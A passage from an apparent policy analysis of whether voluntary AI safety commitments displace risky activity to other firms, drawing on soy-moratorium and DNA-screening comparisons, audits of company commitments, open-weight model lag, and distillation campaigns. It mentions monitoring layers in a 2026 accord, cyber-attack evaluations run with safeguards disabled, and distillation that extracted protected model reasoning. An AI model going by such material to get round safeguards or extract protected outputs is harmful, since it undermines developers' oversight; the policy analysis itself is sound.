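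Heilmayr and colleagues therefore looked for displacement directly. *Success in the Amazon*, an article in The UCSB Current, which Heilmayr's university publishes, reports that the moratorium did not appear to push deforestation into other regions or other kinds of farming. The university's Bren School is more cautious, reporting little evidence of a shift into the Cerrado but a continuing risk of one. Amazon soy production grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019. Farmers had less reason to move as long as they could expand onto old pasture.

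### How much deforestation moved elsewhere

Villoria and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, estimated that 43 to 50 percent of the deforestation avoided by soy traders' existing and proposed policies would reappear elsewhere in Brazil. If that rate applied to the 18,000 square kilometres, the net reduction in deforestation would be between 9,000 and about 10,300 square kilometres. This is only a rough guide, since the rate covers a wider set of policies than the moratorium.

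The two findings can be reconciled because the methods measure different things. A search for displacement near the Amazon can find farmers who moved next door, but it will probably miss a small rise in the price of soy that leads thousands of farmers across a large country to clear slightly more land each. An economic model can include that response, but its result depends on how strongly the modellers think farmers react to prices, just as the textbook leakage rate depends on its elasticities. The estimate by Villoria and colleagues is the better guide to total leakage, though the direct search is better for checking whether farmers moved nearby.

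The traders bought about 90 percent of the soy in the Amazon, but the restriction covered a smaller share of Brazil's soy because it did not apply to farmers elsewhere in the country, who sold into the same market. An AI agreement that covered 90 percent of the computing power in one country would have the same weakness if customers could easily use models from another country.

Villoria and colleagues found almost no leakage of deforestation across borders, even though some soy production moved abroad. Much of it went to the United States, where farmers grew the extra crop on existing farmland. Similarly, if the customers Alder refuses go to a developer that also refuses them, or that can safely serve the harmless ones, the move does no damage.

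### The moratorium in 2026

The moratorium was effective because a few companies that controlled most of the market agreed not to buy from certain suppliers, but this kind of agreement also made it vulnerable to antitrust action. Brazil's antitrust regulator, CADE, ordered the moratorium suspended from 1 January 2026, according to the reference entry *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The Nelson Institute said its future also depended on the country's Supreme Court.

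In *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues write of the moratorium's "likely demise". They expect more deforestation to follow and fear that other companies will hesitate to adopt similar policies. AI developers who agree to limit their pace could face the same legal objection, which would be strongest against an agreement with high coverage.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

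Companies that make custom DNA have made a promise much closer to Alder's. A laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could try to order genetic material from a dangerous virus or a gene for a toxin. In 2009, several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check that customers are who they claim to be. The consortium itself estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, though their share of the number of companies may be different.

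Screening costs money, mainly because a specialist must review the orders that software flags. The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of a biologist's time, so screening takes up a growing share of the revenue from each order. A manufacturer that skips screening can charge less or deliver sooner. Some, but not all, companies outside the consortium screen anyway.

Covering 80 percent of the market would probably be less effective for DNA synthesis than for soy. Traders outside the soy moratorium could handle only a small part of the crop its members refused, because they would need ships and silos to move and store it. Dangerous DNA orders are a tiny fraction of all orders. If they were one in 100,000, a company with 1 percent of the market could fill every order the consortium turned down, and its total sales would rise by only about a tenth of 1 percent. It would need no new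 equipment and might not notice the increase.

Nobody has a good measure of whether customers refused by members of the DNA synthesis consortium give up or buy from a company outside it. Companies keep their orders and refusals confidential, and there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers can send test orders to find out how carefully companies outside the consortium screen, but this does not measure how much business the consortium's caution sends them.

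Governments have begun to treat the gap as a reason for firmer rules. In 2024, the White House asked federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for enforcing screening rather than relying on companies' assurances, and for a way for manufacturers to share information about suspicious customers. Such sharing would reduce leakage among participating companies and could give the first indication of how often refused customers try again elsewhere. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty in the European Union.

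### What makes displacement measurable

Villoria and colleagues could estimate leakage for soy because fields don't move, satellites can measure the hectares farmers clear, and farmers sold to customers through a small number of traders. The other industries have some of these features, and which ones AI has depends on the commitment.

|  | Fixed location | Countable product | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
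| Chemicals | Factories | Reported toxic emissions | None |
| Electricity | Power plants | Electricity and carbon dioxide | None |
| Soy | Fields | Hectares of cleared forest | Traders with about 90 percent of regional purchases |
| DNA synthesis | Factories, mostly | Orders, which companies keep private | Manufacturers with about 80 percent of capacity |
| Training large AI models | Data centres | Computing power, in part | Suppliers of chips and cloud computing |
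| Using AI models | None for models that anyone can download | Requests, which companies keep private | Weak |

The chokepoint did most to limit leakage. The other two features helped researchers measure it but were not enough on their own. Chemical plants have fixed addresses and must report their emissions, but studies of Responsible Care still produced no leakage rate because they used non-members as the comparison group. Soy researchers could compare land covered by the moratorium with similar land outside it and model the market that connected the two.

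A promise to slow the training of larger models most resembles the soy moratorium. Training at the largest scale needs big data centres, which are hard to hide, and a few companies supply the chips and cloud services that other developers depend on. But computing power is a worse measure of danger than cleared land is of deforestation. The same chips can run a weather forecast or train a model that breaks into networks, and better methods let a developer do more with the same chips each year. Elm's models could therefore have become more dangerous even if its computing power had stayed level.

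Promises to refuse dangerous requests are closer to DNA screening. Harmful requests are a small part of the total, one company outside the agreement may be able to handle all of them, and no company can count the requests made to an open-weight model. Where customers still use a company's own service, a researcher might use the same approach as the soy study. If Alder, Birch and Cedar stopped helping hackers but kept helping ordinary programmers, leakage should make requests for hacking help grow faster at Elm than requests for ordinary programming. Elm's natural growth would affect both kinds of request, much as Brazil's government rules affected both kinds of land. The comparison would need Elm's records from before and after the agreement. King and Lenox could study chemical firms outside the voluntary agreement because the law required those firms to report their emissions. They thought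 similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries.

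## Which AI companies signed, and what they then did

Unlike US chemical plants, which must report toxic emissions, AI companies do not have to report risky activity, so researchers who check their promises rely mainly on documents the companies choose to publish. Researchers can more easily establish who signed. The lists of signatories differ a good deal between agreements, and several of the companies missing from them are very large.

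### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen companies that signed in three waves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and all Chinese developers did not sign.

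The signatories made eight promises. They would red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they would study AI's risks to society and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

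The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a bridge to government action. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Unlike in Dawson and Segerson's model, signing therefore did not offer firms a way to avoid regulation.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of existing models. A company that trailed the leaders could have signed it and kept releasing new models that the agreement didn't cover. For the September signatories, most of whom would have promised very little under the July wording, officials changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

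### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others were xAI, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later: MiniMax and 01.ai from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

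According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), each of the twenty companies promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

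That last promise could turn a conduct commitment into a pace commitment, because a company that crossed its own threshold would have to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories with equally dangerous models could have quite different duties. The stricter one would fall behind the other even if both kept their promises.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments organised by the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, none of which had signed in Seoul. The companies promised to test models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and repair weaknesses promptly. An updated version in July 2025 gave more attention to the misuse of AI in high-risk fields. Zhang and colleagues report that its signatories included five companies that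 had not signed the first version.

Counting only the agreements made in Washington and Seoul would therefore miss the promises of several large Chinese developers. It is hard to tell how much those promises added to what Chinese law already required. Since August 2023, the law had required companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A promise to test before release partly repeated this requirement, but a promise to test for other dangers may have gone further, because the assessments dealt mainly with content, discrimination and individual rights.

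### The European code of practice

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have binding duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they are meeting those duties, and other developers must do so another way. A company therefore gains much less by not signing than it would under a purely voluntary agreement.

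The code is also more specific than the earlier agreements. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must have a framework that sorts risks into tiers by what the model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the company must estimate when its models will have them. Signatories must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days any serious cybersecurity breach.

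When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applied to Meta, so its position was different from that of a firm outside the Seoul commitments.

### The White House accord of 2026

According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which is based on reporting by Semafor and Politico, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main author of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The idea came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

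Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four layers of control in the one-page text:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for abilities related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
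- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but until those standards exist, a company could hire an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careless ones do not undercut careful ones. Auditors have an interest in how their market works, but the concern is reasonable when a company can choose who checks it.

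The accord originally had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and announced some. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim to" have their board committees meet. These deadlines are for setting up the controls, so meeting them would not show that the controls work.

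The December list had the same six companies, except that SpaceX replaced xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. Zuckerberg had said he wanted an accord the whole industry could accept. Not everyone who attended the signing joined, even though the accord's demands were modest. Similarly, lighter duties did not attract more students in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues. But the companies had little time to study the draft, which may be why some stayed out.

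### Large companies outside the accord

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House lunch without signing, according to Hindustan Times. Apple did not attend. Large companies have often moved in and out between the two earlier international lists and the accord.

|  | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
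| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

The accord's coverage depends on the comparison group. Twenty-six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023–24, in Seoul or both, and six of them (23 percent) signed the accord. But many of the 26 do not build the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that do, had six members in the 2025 and 2026 studies, and four of them (67 percent) signed the accord.

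A rough measure of capability gives a higher figure. In July 2023, the White House named examples of the most powerful models at the time, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Three of those four developers (75 percent) signed the accord. An updated list would probably add Meta and xAI, which signed, and Chinese developers, which did not. If the promise is to stop models from helping attackers, even one such developer that did not sign could matter more than the percentage that did.

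The accord's coverage would look worse if measured by computing power. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, own a great deal of it and rent much of it to other developers. Their absence would seriously weaken an agreement to limit large training runs, but the accord contains no such limit, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race. Nvidia did sign, and as the leading supplier of AI chips it could help enforce a limit on training, but the accord concerns how companies control their models, not whom they supply with chips.

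Staying out doesn't always mean refusing restrictions. Microsoft had signed both earlier agreements, and its record on the first was better than most signatories'. Some smaller companies may also be outside because nobody has told them the terms. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that if officials briefed only some companies and did not publish the framework, the rest would have to decide whether to take part without seeing it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this and that critics feared it would give the companies inside a head start. A company that wasn't briefed might look like a free-rider even though it never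 had a proper chance to join.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed audit of an AI agreement. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models and whether it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They scored each of the sixteen signatories on all 30 questions, giving a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described.

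Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because some commitments were vague, such as "protecting children". Meta received the point for that commitment because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

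The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13. Companies that joined first scored much higher than those that joined later, and utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early had also done better than later joiners.

| Signatories | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0 percent |
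| Joined in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6 percent |
| Joined in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3 percent |

Apple had less than six months between signing and the end of the audit period, while the other two groups each had more than fifteen. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the first companies' business practices already fit the commitments better. Individual companies' scores support this. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for companies that joined in September.

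The date of signing may matter less than the kind of company that signed. The forum's members build advanced models, and they had more of the staff and documents that counted toward the score. Membership also helped them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of the gap. Several later signatories mainly used or adapted other companies' models, so some of the commitments hardly applied to them.

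### Promises that companies kept and promises they did not

All sixteen companies published information about what their models could do. They had a good commercial reason to, since this information also advertises the models. Only seven could show that they had red-teamed their models internally, and only OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. Those two were also the only companies that could show they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

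Companies scored highest, averaging 92 percent, on the commitment to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. That figure is misleading because companies that made no models for generating sound or images received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a failure here could undo much of the other work. The three questions covered whether a company described its security for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited which employees could reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three, and most signatories scored zero.

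The companies performed poorly, but their exact average score is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The introduction gives an average of 17 percent and lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies with no points.

A zero on weight security is weaker evidence of shirking than a zero on most other questions. Some of these companies had few models of their own to protect, and others may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure would be unwise. But at least one company met each of the three requirements publicly, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

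Companies may also understand a promise differently from the people checking it. Meta thought it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but received no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. These disputes concern the wording of the commitments as much as the companies' conduct, and they would have been easier to settle if the commitments had defined what counted as success.

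### Missing and weak safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories and five from other countries. By December 2025, the number of companies with published frameworks was still twelve.

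Failing to publish is clearly shirking, because publication was part of the promise, but it does not prove that a company ignored the risks. DeepSeek, which made its commitments in China rather than Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the tests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results from their risk evaluations.

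Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If another American signatory now publishes one, the law may be the reason, so any later improvement in the Seoul count will be harder to interpret. The count also does not reflect changes to frameworks already published. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

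The frameworks also vary in quality. In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. SaferAI found that companies generally failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, although the strongest promise made in Seoul depends on such a threshold. A low rating does not always mean that a company broke its promise, since the companies agreed to publish frameworks, not to meet SaferAI's standard. But without a clear threshold, it is almost impossible to tell when a company should have paused and did not.

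### Whether signing made a difference

These audits are fairly good at finding promises with no public evidence that the company kept them, but much worse at showing whether signing changed the company's behavior. Anthropic might have red-teamed its models just as thoroughly without the White House commitments, and a company can raise its score by describing something it has done for years. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they changed as a result.

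A better test would score the same companies before and after an agreement, along with similar companies that did not sign. Suppose signatories' scores rose from 35 to 53 percent while non-signatories' rose from 30 to 40. Signing would appear to have added 8 points (18 minus 10). That figure would be too low if the agreement had also improved the non-signatories, as Responsible Care may have done. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their results cannot support this comparison.

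The audits provide still less evidence about leakage. Most of the 2023 commitments gave customers little reason to leave, since a company can publish a report or reward people who find flaws without turning anyone away. Refusing dangerous requests or delaying a release is more likely to move activity elsewhere, but none of the 30 questions measured where refused customers went. If OpenAI turned away a hacker who then used another company's model, neither OpenAI's score nor the other company's, if it had one, would change. All sixteen signatories could score 100 percent at any leakage rate, even one above 100 percent.

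## How models, computing power and staff move between firms

Where refused customers go depends on what other developers can offer them. If Elm's best model were five years behind Alder's, a refusal by Alder would protect people almost as well as a refusal by the whole industry. In practice, developers behind the leaders trail by only months. They would build on the leaders' models and methods, rent chips and hire staff even without a safety commitment, so we cannot tell from the total movement between firms how much a commitment increases or reduces it.

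### How far open-weight models lag

When a firm refuses a customer, the customer's simplest alternative is an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove many of the model's safeguards.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up. They used an index that combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model to score strictly higher than the older leader. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored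 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

Edwards and Emberson warn that the real lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. If that applied to the four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the analysis notes that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

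Other estimates vary with the models compared and the tests used. Epoch AI had earlier put the open-weight lag at three months, and it has also compared Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, with American ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Comparison | Lag behind the leading models |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
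| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |

A general score may be a poor guide to a particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for instance, reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The most relevant evidence for an agreement about hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models and reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

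The range partly reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when new, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was longer than seven months.

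AISI cautioned that the estimate might not hold for two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July provided an early test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites, contradicting estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

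|  | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting software flaws | 24 percent | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hacker would therefore be choosing between a stronger model that refuses and a weaker one that helps. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. That may be enough to break into a poorly protected small business.

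### What a short lag does to a leader's safeguards

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar develop a new ability that hackers want, and their refusals prevent 10 units of risky activity a month. Four months later an open-weight model gains the same ability, and every refused customer switches to it. In the first year the signatories cut 120 units and 80 reappear outside, so the leakage rate is 67 percent. As long as the open model has caught up, the calculation is:

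Leakage rate so far = 1 − (lag ÷ time since the signatories began refusing)

| Lag | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Total activity prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33 percent | 67 percent | 83 percent | 40 units |
| 7 months | 0 percent | 42 percent | 71 percent | 70 units |
| 10 months | 0 percent | 17 percent | 58 percent | 100 units |

The total in the last column stops growing once the open model catches up, even if the signatories keep refusing. Their safeguards delay the activity by the length of the lag. The open model's release is ordinary diffusion, and leakage occurs when refused customers switch to it.

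Real leakage should be lower, because some customers give up or find the open model too difficult to run. Price is unlikely to deter customers, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A delay can still help if people use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If software companies take no more than four months to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find, the activity will do less damage when it later reappears. A delay helps less against dangers that nobody can fix in a few months.

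A pace commitment could weaken these safeguards. If the three leaders paused, other firms would lag less far behind them, and the leaders' refusals would then cause less delay.

Safety commitments only indirectly influence whether firms outside them publish their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to government strategy, executives' beliefs and business incentives as influences on that decision. For example, Baidu switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, once a leading advocate of open weights, moved towards closed models. A safety agreement could add to the business incentive to publish if its members refused so many legitimate requests that customers wanted an alternative.

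Signatories can control whether they publish their own models' weights. OpenAI and Google have published weights, though for models well below their best. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, the closed model it released two days later, scored 150.0. An agreement that covered only the models companies run for their customers would still let signatories publish weights for other firms to use.

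### Distillation

A firm without access to a leading firm's model weights can still train its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) extended the accusation to six Chinese developers and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to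 extract its models' protected reasoning, the working notes a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

Anthropic and OpenAI can count suspicious requests on their own systems, so their evidence is strongest on how much data left those systems. They cannot see what a rival used for training, and they have a commercial interest in portraying competitors as copiers. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's performance, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and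 training tools.

### How much distillation can transfer

Epoch AI takes a middle position. It estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability several times over, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the computing disadvantage that many Chinese and open-weight developers face. The evidence is patchy, and results vary widely between tests. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained using its larger R1 model scored 92.8 percent on a set of maths problems, close to R1's 97.3 percent. On difficult science questions, it scored 49.1 percent, compared with R1's 71.5 percent.

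The amount of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to distillation. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a developer that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task usually also needs to train its model by trial and error on a large scale, using its own tools and computing power.

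A promise to refuse dangerous requests could limit what distillation passes on. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, leaving few such answers to copy. If so, Alder's refusals would keep hacking ability from Elm as well as from Alder's customers.

The Kimi K3 results do not establish this, however, because exploiting software flaws may be harder to learn than building websites, or Moonshot may have put more effort into skills that sell. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, so refusals gave limited protection there, if any. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, an ability that Alder allows only under supervision could reach Elm's customers with no supervision.

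### Did tighter defences move the copying elsewhere?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new measures had cut the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic said the system wrongly flagged less than 0.1 percent of legitimate use. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Anthropic had accused Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3.

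The copying may have moved from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. IBTimes UK describes a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not confirmed this, and nobody had published account records or training data that would confirm it.

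If the account is right, Anthropic's percentage overstates the benefit to the industry. For example, if the data taken from Claude fell from 100 units to 5 while the data taken from Astra rose by 60, about 63 percent of the reduction would have moved to Astra, and the total would have fallen by 35 units instead of 95. This is one of the few reported cases in which one AI company's precautions may have shifted an activity to another. It would not be leakage from the White House Accord, because both companies had signed it and Anthropic's new defences were its own measure.

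A pace commitment would affect distillation differently. If Alder released nothing new for six months, Elm could keep learning from the existing model but would have no better one to copy. A company could get the same result without slowing down if it kept its best models for itself or selected customers. Epoch AI lists this practice among the reasons distillation may not keep followers close to the leaders.

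### Copied methods and cheaper training

Researchers at different companies read the same papers, talk to one another and change jobs, so methods spread even when companies don't share their models. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

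Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests they cannot copy everything they need. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially from open models.

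Catch-up efficiency measures how much less computing power a later developer needs to reach an ability someone else already has. Estimates made by comparing models in the data behind Epoch AI's index can vary widely.

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar or higher score | Time between | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 6 times |
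| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 3 months | 8 times |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 7 months | 86 times |

The first pair implies an almost threefold annual saving in training computation, or slightly more if DeepSeek-V3's higher score is counted. The other two pairs imply savings of thousands of times a year, which is implausible. Those figures mostly reflect differences between companies. Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size, and Epoch's estimate of the model's training computation is speculative. Distillation or tuning for the benchmarks may also have raised the later models' scores. A catch-up figure is therefore a poor measure of how fast methods spread unless it accounts for how the two companies trained their models.

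A leading AI developer can keep its advantage even as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of ability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level with its existing budget. If the cost of a given ability falls to a third each year, a company with $100 million can train next year what would cost $300 million today, and a company with $1 billion can train what would cost $3 billion. The company with the larger budget therefore remains ahead and will probably discover new abilities first.

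A pause changes this, because the leader gives up the performance effect while others still benefit from cheaper training. Suppose Elm has a tenth of the computing power it would need today to match Alder, and Alder pauses.

|  | Elm's computing power stays the same | Elm's computing power triples each year |
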